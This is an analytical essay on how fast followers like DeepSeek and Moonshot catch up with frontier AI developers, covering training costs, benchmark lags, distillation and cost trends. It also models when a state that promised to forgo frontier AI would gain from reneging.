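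DeepSeek first published a cost for R1 in the version of its paper that appeared in Nature in September 2025. The training added to the base model took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent. The first version took 101,000 of these hours, the final one took 41,000, and creating training examples took 5,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the $294,000 comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, although news reports often gave the smaller figure as the cost of training R1. The added training accounts for about 5% of the chip time behind R1. The $294,000 also omits preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model.

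Some costs are hard to assign to either V3 or R1. R1 started from V3's base model, but the finished V3 also learned from the answers of an internal reasoning model in the R1 series. The 5,000 GPU hours reported for V3's post-training are far too few to include training that reasoning model.

Outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. DeepSeek had spent more in total. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* cites an unconfirmed report that the company had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. The $6 million is best understood as the cost of repeating the final training runs when a team already has the chips and knows what to do. A state doing this for the first time would spend an amount closer to DeepSeek's total.

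Josephson notes that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024, took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. This is 11 times as many hours as V3 took, on better chips, and would cost $62 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Most of the difference probably comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, because Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as V3 does. But the comparison favors DeepSeek, because Llama is one of the two models that Scher's critics considered unusually inefficient.

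### A break with the trend or a point on it

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, its app had overtaken ChatGPT in the app rankings, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Many investors took the low cost as a sign that the leading American companies had spent billions on an advantage that others could get for very little. They had some reason to think so, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in 2023 that training its foundation model cost "much more" than $100 million, as CTV News reported.

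Amodei thought DeepSeek's engineering was impressive but its costs unsurprising, because he guessed that efficiency improved fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, his main point of comparison, 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so he expected a newcomer to be able to match it for a third or a quarter of the cost. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by a margin equivalent to about a factor of 2 in training cost. Taking both factors into account, a model 8 times cheaper to train than Sonnet would have been normal for the time. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so V3 was perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was on trend at best, and that the novelty was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

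Altman's figure gives a similar result. If he was talking about GPT-4, the cost fell from over $100 million to $5.6 million in 21 months, a factor of at least 18, or about 5 per year. V3 is also a better model than the original GPT-4, so the cost of a fixed capability must have fallen faster. Even so, a factor of 5 is near the bottom of the range researchers have estimated for chips and methods combined. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025) likewise placed DeepSeek within the long-run trend of falling compute needs.

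Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, since he leads a competitor and his essay argues for tighter export controls. He also gave only a rough cost for Sonnet. But his argument holds up even if his numbers are off by a factor of 2, unlike the comparison between DeepSeek's final run and the total spending of American companies. *Anthropic CEO*, a reply posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, suggested that momentum might soon put Chinese models in the lead, but that hadn't happened by the summer of 2026.

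DeepSeek's V3 is more worrying for an agreement on restraint if falling costs explain it than if it depended on one brilliant team. Other states couldn't count on having such a team, but if costs are falling generally, any competent team with a few thousand chips should be able to do something similar, and do it more cheaply each year.

R1's low cost had a more temporary cause. Amodei pointed out that reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, so nobody had spent much on it, and raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains. For a short time, several companies with a good base model could match the leader. He expected this to end as spending on that stage rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. Catching up may therefore be unusually cheap just after the leaders discover a new kind of training, and a government choosing when to renege would want to watch for such moments.

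### The followers since R1

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists estimated training compute where it can. These estimates are rough, especially for American companies that don't publish their figures, and Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 126.0 |
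| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3×10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0×10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6×10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2×10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8×10²⁴ | 148.2 |

The updated R1 came out three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and matched it with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot, came out five and a half months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it with perhaps an eleventh of the compute. DeepSeek's training compute barely grew between the updated R1 and V3.2, while its score rose by four points. The uncertainty ranges of those two scores overlap, so the size of the gain is doubtful. Still, Epoch AI's table contains enough such cases to rule out that V3 was a lucky exception.

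By mid-2026 the followers were building much larger models. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July, and Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion three days later. He expected DeepSeek's V4 to leave its preview stage the same month. Zhipu's GLM series and Xiaomi's MiMo series also have open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters. Xiaomi is best known for its phones, so the followers include firms that don't specialize in AI.

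The newer models also seem more useful in practice. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claimed that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic sells. The claim about R1 is surely too strong, given that people had downloaded it 10.9 million times by September 2025. But a model can match the leading models in a mathematics competition long before customers would pay to use it instead.

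### What a lag of four months means

Analysts usually measure the gap between followers and leaders in months. Epoch AI at first found that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best models overall. For the period from January 2026 it found four months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. These comparisons treat open models as followers and closed models, whose weights are private, as leaders. In practice they mostly compare China with the United States. In April 2026, for example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored higher than the best closed model from Alibaba, another Chinese company.

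In yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the calculation looks like this:

*lag = release date of the open model − earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as well*

On another index, from Artificial Analysis, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after the closed model GPT-5.4 reached that score. By June, the best closed model scored 60. The lag measures how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current level. The follower may need much longer than that to reach today's frontier.

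Epoch's own figures show how much these two quantities can differ. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A follower four months behind by the first measure could therefore need to make as much progress as a leading company made in twice that time.

Single comparisons are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range from 148 to 159. At the bottom of that range it would be no better than models from the summer of 2025, and at the top it would match the frontier in the month it was released. Averaging over several models reduces this error, but if followers tune their models to public benchmarks more than leaders do, every lag will still look shorter than it is.

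The lag also depends on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them about seven months behind on a test of understanding photographs of half-assembled furniture. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, expects open models to stay close in coding, where public code is plentiful and a program can check the answers. In other fields it describes "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible.

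The cyber result is probably more relevant than the general index to a state interested in military or intelligence uses. It is also more alarming, because users can strip the safeguards from an open model. A model half a year old may still find weaknesses in computers whose owners have not updated them.

Other measures make the gap look narrower or wider, depending on who uses them. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Models with similar votes can still differ widely on hard tasks that few users try. The same article reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China "substantially behind". The US government's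 Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found the best American models ahead on almost every benchmark, most clearly in software engineering and cyber tasks, though DeepSeek has released newer models since then.

A government can't use any of these lags to estimate how long it would take to catch up after years of restraint. The lags come from companies that never stopped working, and they are measured from when the leaders release a model, although the leaders may have been using it internally for some time. They also depend on the leaders' speed, so the same Chinese progress would close the gap if American companies slowed down.

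### Four ways to catch up

Followers have caught up through their own research, published methods, open weights and distillation. DeepSeek used at least the first three.

DeepSeek's own research includes the load-balancing correction, the 8-bit training and the group comparison behind R1. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese papers as genuine. Chinese laboratories now learn from one another as well as from the leaders. Zhipu, for example, has adopted a technique that DeepSeek developed after R1 to reduce the computation needed for attention, the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another.

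DeepSeek drew on published methods such as the Transformer and the mixture of experts. A follower can also learn from a product without a paper, because the product shows that something is possible. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, but DeepSeek still reached similar results within months because it knew that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model and that the effort was likely to succeed.

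DeepSeek combined open weights with distillation. It generated about 800,000 worked examples with its own models and used them to train six smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. All six became strong reasoners. The examples average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens, equivalent to 0.03% of the text in V3's pre-training. Generating them took 5,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rent. Once a developer has a strong model, passing on part of that model's ability can be extremely cheap if the recipient already has a decent base model to train.

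Developers can also distill a rival's model without permission, which is the kind of distillation that governments argue about. Anthropic published a report on large campaigns that it attributed to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind described similar campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide who was querying the models. Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, the White House issued a memorandum alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign actors based mainly in China. Fudan University treats this as part of the pressure within the United States for tighter chip controls.

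DeepSeek denied that R1's success depended on rivals' outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* states that V3's pre-training used only ordinary web pages and e-books. But some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek said it hadn't added such text on purpose.

The denial and the accusations of 2026 may both be true. DeepSeek was describing models from the winter of 2024–25, while the American companies reported campaigns they had detected by early 2026. The companies can see suspicious patterns of questions, but not how a rival used the answers or how much its model improved. Their commercial interest in tighter controls is another reason for caution about their claims, although three competitors have reported much the same behaviour.

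Chan thinks the distillation campaigns are serious but don't fully explain Chinese progress, since the technique can improve a model only so far. He also credits efficient engineering, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. This seems the most reasonable view of the evidence. It doesn't settle how far Chinese models would lag if distillation stopped, and no published estimate separates the effect of distillation from that of the other factors.

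### Which of these would survive an agreement

The four channels would respond differently to a general halt and to an agreement under which only one state holds back.

| Channel | If the leaders stop too | If only one state holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Own research | Small experiments continue, large ones would break the halt | The state does less itself, but others continue |
| Published methods | Old papers remain, and fewer new ones appear | New papers keep coming, as long as the leaders publish |
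| Open weights | Existing copies remain, but nothing stronger comes out | Stronger models keep appearing |
| Distillation | Possible up to the frozen frontier while the models stay in service | The models available to copy keep improving |

Under a general halt, a state that reneged could still use everything published beforehand to reach the frozen frontier. To go further, it would have to rely on its own research, because it would have no stronger model to imitate and no example like o1 to show that an approach works. DeepSeek and its successors have almost always had somebody ahead of them, so their record is weak evidence of how fast a state could move beyond the frontier under a halt.

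If only one state holds back and the others compensate it with access to a model, that access could help it catch up later. The other states can end API access, but they can't take back answers that the recipient has already saved. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would be a tiny share of the traffic from a country whose schools, hospitals and ministries all used the same model. Developers could look for suspicious patterns, but a customer can hide them by spreading requests across many accounts, as in the networks that developers have reported.

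Leaders could close some of these channels without halting by publishing less, keeping their weights private and limiting what each customer may ask. These steps would also reduce the benefits they share with states that keep their promises. The largest part of what a new follower needs would still be available, because thousands of people already have copies of V3, R1 and their successors.

### How far the Chinese record applies elsewhere

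DeepSeek went from its founding to R1 in little more than a year and a half, which could give a smaller state some encouragement. It also left later entrants better placed than it had been, because they can now download a strong base model, by far the most expensive part of R1. The additional training that turned the base model into R1 used 512 chips for under two weeks.

But DeepSeek was a new company in a country with many experienced researchers. According to Chan, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading conference, in 2022. Alibaba, one of DeepSeek's domestic competitors, planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. A government that has kept its promise of restraint for a decade may have neither the specialists nor the companies that train them, unless it maintained both through permitted work.

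DeepSeek also received the H800s it used for R1 from Nvidia before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023. RAND argues that slow updates to the rules gave Chinese companies time to stockpile chips, and that smuggling and weak oversight of chip manufacturers added to the supply. A state that was forgoing frontier AI under inspection would have trouble building such a stockpile unnoticed. China also has its own chipmakers, which supplied 41% of its market for AI chips in 2025. According to Fudan University, DeepSeek's V4 works with several domestic chips, including Huawei's. That doesn't mean DeepSeek trained V4 on them, but few other countries could expect even this much independence from foreign chipmakers.

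Experience may be the hardest thing to replace. Josephson observes that V3's most helpful innovations work best at large scale, so a team with only a few dozen chips might never have noticed their value. DeepSeek could learn from V2 and its smaller trials. A newcomer can read about the methods that worked, but papers usually contain much less about the failures and the practical skill of keeping thousands of chips busy for weeks.

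The Chinese followers are therefore better evidence about a large power that pauses but keeps its laboratories working than about a state with no AI industry. China might need a few months to catch up after a short pause. A state starting from little would more likely need years to develop a comparable model of its own, even though it might be able to afford the final training run from the start.

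## Why matching the leaders stays expensive

The companies DeepSeek was chasing could use most of the same improvements in chips and methods. A leader that learns to train last year's model for a tenth of the money usually spends as much as before, or more, on a better one. Latecomers can therefore match older models cheaply while the leaders keep building better ones.

### The access effect and the performance effect

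Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. An actor spends some amount on training compute. The hardware of the day determines how many operations the money buys, and the methods of the day determine how well a model trained with that many operations performs:

*performance = methods(hardware(spending))*

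The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. An actor who keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model each year, which they call the performance effect, and the largest spender benefits from this as much as anyone.

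Their example follows a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, who all want a model with "Capability X". Suppose, for illustration, that X costs $1 billion at the start and gets ten times cheaper each year, while the three budgets stay at $100 million, $10 million and $1 million. The large investor reaches X after one year, the company after two and the individual after three. By then, the large investor's $100 million buys what would have cost $100 billion at the start.

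Pilz and colleagues conclude that most dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons, will appear first in the largest investors' models and then spread. Heim and Pilz write in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that by the time another company reaches one dangerous capability, the leader may already have a more dangerous one. The leader's government then has some time to prepare, for instance by using the stronger model to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where attack could be much easier than defence. States that pay others to forgo development while continuing their own would get this warning about what those others might soon be able to build. After a general halt, the first model with a new dangerous capability would probably belong to whoever broke the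 agreement.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that actors can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, which widens the gap, though published or stolen weights narrow it. The model doesn't estimate the size of the leaders' advantage, and on some tasks the advantage hardly matters because performance reaches a ceiling and others can catch up. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so further spending on that task makes little difference.

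### Whether cheap models converge on the best ones

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will have a similar effect on language models in general. They compare a leader whose spending grows 3.6 times a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both start with the same budget, and both benefit from chips that improve 1.4 times a year and methods that improve 2.8 times. The comparison uses a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of ordinary text:

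*loss = 1.7 + 1070 × compute^(−0.155)*

Loss can't fall below 1.7 in this equation, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Both developers start about 0.85 above that floor. The leader pulls ahead at first, and the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, because the leader has little left to gain while better chips and methods keep helping the meek developer. By the tenth year the leader is spending about $340 million, while the meek developer is still spending $1,000. In the twentieth year the leader would have to spend over $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. Its spending would therefore level off long before then, which would make the gap even smaller.

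The timing is sensitive to the exponent. With the value from an older study, the gap peaks after about ten years. A small gap in loss is also hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, and by their formula even a gap of 0.01 takes only about 265 tokens to detect. People are much worse judges, but two models with a small difference in average loss could still differ greatly on the rare passages that require difficult reasoning.

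Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models sold at a fixed price of $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best were closing in on the overall leaders on a test of academic knowledge. Among models of a fixed size, a rough substitute for a fixed training budget, the gap seemed constant or growing. The evidence for convergence is therefore stronger for people who use models than for people who train them. Developers also now rely heavily on training models by trial and error and on the models' own output. The authors doubt that their argument holds for models trained in these ways, because such models can acquire skills that human text doesn't contain.

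A year later the same three researchers and two colleagues narrowed the claim. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%. On measures without a limit, it closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with compute. The length of task a model can complete is an important measure of the second kind. If a model gets each step wrong with probability *ε*, and every step has to succeed, it will complete half of all tasks with this many steps:

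*steps ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε*

Suppose that a follower gets 1% of steps wrong and the leader 0.5%. The follower can handle tasks of 69 steps and the leader 139. Some years later, the follower's error rate is 0.1% and the leader's is 0.01%. The gap between their error rates has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.09 percentage points, but the follower can now handle tasks of about 690 steps and the leader about 6,900. A customer who checks every step would barely notice the difference, while one who wants a month of unsupervised work would probably pay a lot for it.

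In chess, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so beating humans no longer takes a large budget. But extra computing power can still be an advantage when two chess programs play each other.

The two arguments are therefore mostly compatible, because Pilz and colleagues explain who gets a capability first, while the meek-models argument concerns when being first stops mattering. A forgoing state that wants to cross a fixed threshold, such as reliably reproducing a known software vulnerability, can expect to afford it eventually. Fogelson and colleagues infer that export controls on chips only delay such capabilities but can preserve a lasting gap where performance has no useful limit. They also warn that the gap usually widens before it closes and that convergence may take a long time, so a government planning for the next decade shouldn't count on convergence.

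### What the leaders spend

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Cheaper chips offset only part of that growth, so developers spend more. Epoch AI earlier found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A newer chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's database, shows that the most expensive run as of July 2026 cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's after inflation, which means the cost has roughly doubled each year since 2023. If the cost kept doubling annually, matching the leaders' largest run would be 32 times as expensive after five years. If it grew 2.4-fold a year, the increase would be 80-fold.

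Leaders need these increases because improving a model takes so much compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute if methods stay the same. Better methods reduce the compute leaders need, but they also reduce the compute a follower needs to reach an older level of capability.

Data centres cost far more than any single training run. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expected to spend $720–740 billion for the year. Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years is less than a tenth of that annual figure. Not all of the American spending goes into frontier AI, since these companies also rent computers to customers of every kind, so the total isn't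 what it would cost to match the leaders. But a state that wanted to train and use models on the leaders' scale would need facilities of the same order.

It's unclear how long companies can sustain this spending. Five American companies, including Oracle, invested $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, slightly more than the $542.9 billion in cash that their operations generated, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reported that 52% of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one of the large data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Alphabet, Google's parent company, nevertheless expects to spend over $300 billion in 2027. If the leaders' budgets levelled off, the cost of matching their models would rise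 more slowly, although those models would keep improving with better chips and methods.

### What it costs to use a model

A model is trained once, but somebody has to pay for computation every time it answers. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked these costs from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price anyone charged for them. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. On a set of difficult science questions, the estimated factor was 5.3, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On a test of repairing software it was 4.7, but with only 13 data points, the interval included the possibility that costs did not fall.

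Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose 3 to 18 times a year. Tokens became cheaper, but each new record-holder tended to be larger or to write much longer chains of reasoning before answering. If computation becomes ten times cheaper and the next improvement needs a hundred times as much, the bill rises tenfold. Each test had only five to seven record-setting models, so the exact rates are doubtful, but the direction is the same as for training costs.

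The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of running AI models is a persistent burden, because a developer can spread the cost of training over more users but has to pay again for each use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any fixed capability falls quickly, very roughly by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, scoring about 27% on a test of advanced mathematics took 43 million tokens. That December, it took 5 million and cost about a third as much. Some of this progress may not carry over outside tests, since small models that learned from larger ones tend to be more brittle. Ord's concern also still applies to a state trying to match the leaders, because the cost of the newest capabilities has not yet had time to fall.

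Using a model throughout a country can easily take more chips than training it. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text, and running the finished model takes two. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so processing 44 trillion tokens for users would take as much computation as training it did. If 50 million people each used 100,000 tokens a day, including those used by software agents on their behalf, they would reach that total in nine days. Serving them would occupy about 13,000 H800 chips around the clock, compared with the 2,048 DeepSeek used for training, even if the chips worked as efficiently as they did in training. The country would need more chips than that to handle busy hours and to make up for the time chips often spend waiting for data from memory when they answer users.

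The world's supply of memory would limit the most demanding uses. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. A country running a million frontier agents continuously would need 0.6% to 3% of that memory.

A state that secretly trained a model on a small cluster would therefore gain much less than a state that could put the same model to work across its economy. An intelligence agency might not care, because a few hundred copies could be enough to search an opponent's software for flaws. But in a longer contest, a rival with an equally good model and far more chips could run more copies faster.

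### A fixed capability, parity or a lead

A state that promises not to develop frontier AI may be giving up a fixed level of capability, parity with the leaders, or a lead over everyone else. The cost and usefulness of each change differently over time.

| Renounced option | General halt | One-sided restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability | Gets cheaper, probably more slowly than before. Its usefulness changes little. | Gets cheaper fastest. It stays useful for tasks of fixed difficulty but loses value against stronger rivals. |
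| Parity | Means reaching the frozen frontier, so it gets cheaper. It removes the advantage of states that were ahead. | Gets more expensive while the leaders' budgets grow. It is useful only as long as the state keeps up. |
| Lead | Gets cheaper, but there is no stronger model to copy. It is very valuable until others restart. | Requires overtaking leaders who can respond. It is very valuable but too expensive for most states. |

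A general halt makes a lead unusually cheap. Suppose that the largest run before the halt cost $500 million and that a clear lead takes ten times as much compute, which would cost $5 billion when the halt begins. If chips keep improving 1.5 times a year and progress in methods slows to 2 times a year, the same run would cost about $20 million after five years. The full project, including experiments and mistakes, would cost much more. But more states could afford to try each year, and the lead they could gain would not shrink as long as everyone else kept to the halt.

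When only one side shows restraint, the leaders' progress makes a given capability cheaper to reach but also less decisive. A model that can break into many computers in 2026 might find few openings in 2031 if defenders have used newer models to repair their software. How many targets an attacker could handle, and how quickly, would also depend on how many chips each side has. A state that wanted the model only for medical advice or teaching could probably buy something as good abroad.

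A middling power that agrees to one-sided restraint gives up little by renouncing parity or a lead, since it could rarely afford either. Its promise is valuable mainly because it gives up developing fixed levels of capability, which will become cheaper to reach. In China's case, giving up parity is probably the most valuable part of the promise. If the leaders' spending keeps growing, each year of restraint would make it more expensive for China to return to the frontier, so China might prefer to break the agreement early or never sign it. If the states paying for restraint offered both countries the same terms, they could easily pay one too much and the other too little.

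### When the weights are free

A forgoing state may get a fixed capability without developing anything. If its promise covers development but allows use, it can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. The value of the option it has given up is then roughly

*value of the model it could develop − value of the best model it can use anyway − cost of development*

A government might, for example, value a frontier model at $10 billion and an open model a few months behind it at $8 billion. Developing its own frontier model would then gain it only $2 billion before costs. If its own model were no better than the open one, the government would gain little except independence.

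This case is already realistic for many uses. *The Price of Progress* compares models on price and performance, and in November 2025 open models made up much of the low- and medium-cost range, while closed models had the best scores. In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models in October 2026. A state that can use such a model should accept less compensation for its restraint than a state that would otherwise have no model at all.

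The paying states also lose some influence, because access to their models is worth less to a state that has a free alternative. They get less safety for their money too, because the forgoing state can acquire a dangerous capability by downloading it, without breaking its promise.

Open weights don't give a state everything it needs to match the leaders. Publishers can stop releasing new models, and a general halt to development would also end releases. Either would leave a state that has no developers of its own dependent on old models. An army may also hesitate to rely on a model that a rival trained, because hidden behaviour is hard to rule out. And the state would still need chips to run the model, so an embargo could prevent it from using the model widely.

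An agreement would also have to define what counts as development. If a state that had promised not to develop models could still train a downloaded one further, as DeepSeek did with V3's base model to make R1, it could gain new capabilities without breaking its promise. If the agreement banned such training, inspectors would have to look for projects as small and short as the one that produced R1.

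## How falling costs change the gain from breaking a deal

When the cost of catching up falls every year, a state that has promised to forgo frontier AI has to decide when to break its promise as well as whether to break it. A small illustrative model shows how the two decisions interact. Its dollar figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured what frontier AI would be worth to a government. Only the rates at which costs fall are supported by some evidence.

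### The gain in each year

Let *B* be the value of the capability to the forgoing state, net of the penalties it expects. For example, if the capability is worth $16 billion, the attempt has a three-in-four chance of success and the expected penalties come to $2 billion, then *B* is $10 billion. Let *K* be the catch-up cost, which starts at *K₀* = $100 billion when the state signs and falls at a constant rate *g*:

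*K(t) = K₀e^(−gt)*

*gain from reneging at time t = B − K(t)*

Compensation isn't in the formula because the model assumes that the paying states delivered all of it at signing. If only chips improve, at about their recent rate, the cost falls by a factor of 1.5 each year (*g* = 0.41). If methods also improve threefold each year, which is the best-known estimate, the cost falls by a factor of 4.5 each year (*g* = 1.50).

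| Years after signing | Gain if cost falls 1.5 times a year ($ billion) | Gain if cost falls 4.5 times a year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −90.0 | −90.0 |
| 1 | −56.7 | −12.2 |
| 2 | −34.4 | 5.1 |
| 4 | −9.8 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 9.2 | 10.0 |

The gain from breaking the deal becomes positive when *K* falls below *B*. This takes ln(*K₀*/*B*) ÷ *g* years, or 5.7 years at the slower rate and 1.5 years at the faster one.

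These dates are probably too early, because in the model the cost of the whole project falls as fast as the cost of computation. If $5 billion of the $100 billion went on staff and buildings that never got cheaper, the gain would turn positive after 7.3 years or 2.0 years. If those fixed costs exceeded $10 billion, the gain would never turn positive, however cheap chips became. The gain therefore depends a good deal on whether a state already has engineers and data centres that it pays for from another budget.

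### Why the best date comes later

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains why the rule taught to business students, to invest when the present value of a project's income is at least as large as its cost, fails when the investor can postpone the spending but can't undo it. In his example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds. At 10% interest, building the factory today has an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the owner should wait.

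Economists call the right to make such an investment later a real option. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) develops the theory by analogy with financial options, which let their holder buy a share at a set price. A forgoing state gives up an option of the same form, since it could pay *K* at a date of its choosing and receive *B*. Breaking the promise is also hard to undo, because the state could resell some of its chips but couldn't easily regain its partners' trust.

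Because the catch-up cost is falling, waiting can pay even when nothing is uncertain. (This simpler case is older than the theory of real options: *Invest or Exit?* (2019) credits a 1968 paper by Barzel with working out when to adopt a technology whose future profits are known.) Once the gain is positive, a state that waits a little longer loses interest on it, at a rate of *r(B − K)* a year, where *r* is the discount rate. It saves money because the project gets cheaper, at a rate of *gK* a year. The best date is when the two are equal:

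*r(B − K) = gK, so K = rB ÷ (r + g)*

With a discount rate of 5% and a cost that falls by a factor of 4.5 each year, the state should wait until year 3.8, when the cost is down to $0.32 billion. Reneging then yields $9.7 billion, worth $8.0 billion at signing. The state therefore gives up an option worth $8.0 billion when it signs, even though reneging that day would lose $90 billion. If the state paying for the promise looked only at that immediate loss, it would conclude that its partner was giving up nothing. At the slower rate of decline, the best date to renege is in year 11.1, and the option is worth $5.1 billion at signing.

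The renounced option also becomes more valuable with time, even though *B* stays the same. Until the best date, its value grows at the discount rate, from $8.0 billion at signing to $8.8 billion two years later. After that date, its value equals the gain from reneging at once, which levels off at $10 billion.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved the harder problem in which the benefit, the cost or both move at random. They found that the investor should wait until the benefit reaches a certain multiple of the cost. If neither has a trend, interest is 2% and the benefit varies by about 14% a year, the multiple is 2. If the benefit instead shrinks by 5% a year, the multiple is still about 1.2.

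In the AI example the multiple is far higher, at 9 for the slower decline and 31 for the faster one, and nearly all of this comes from the trend rather than from random movement in the cost. If the cost varied by 50% a year around the 1.5-fold trend, McDonald and Siegel's formula would put the option's value at signing at about $5.2 billion instead of $5.1 billion. I think the real-options literature usually puts too much weight on uncertainty, at least for this problem. A cost that falls so steeply gives the state a reason to wait even if it knows exactly what the cost will be next year.

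A state with a small budget can lose almost nothing by complying early on. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking 1999 note by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, calculates when a researcher should wait and buy a faster computer later. If computers double in speed every 18 months, waiting gives an earlier finish for any calculation that would take more than 26 months on today's machine. For one that would take 41 months, the best plan is to wait a year and then compute for 26 months.

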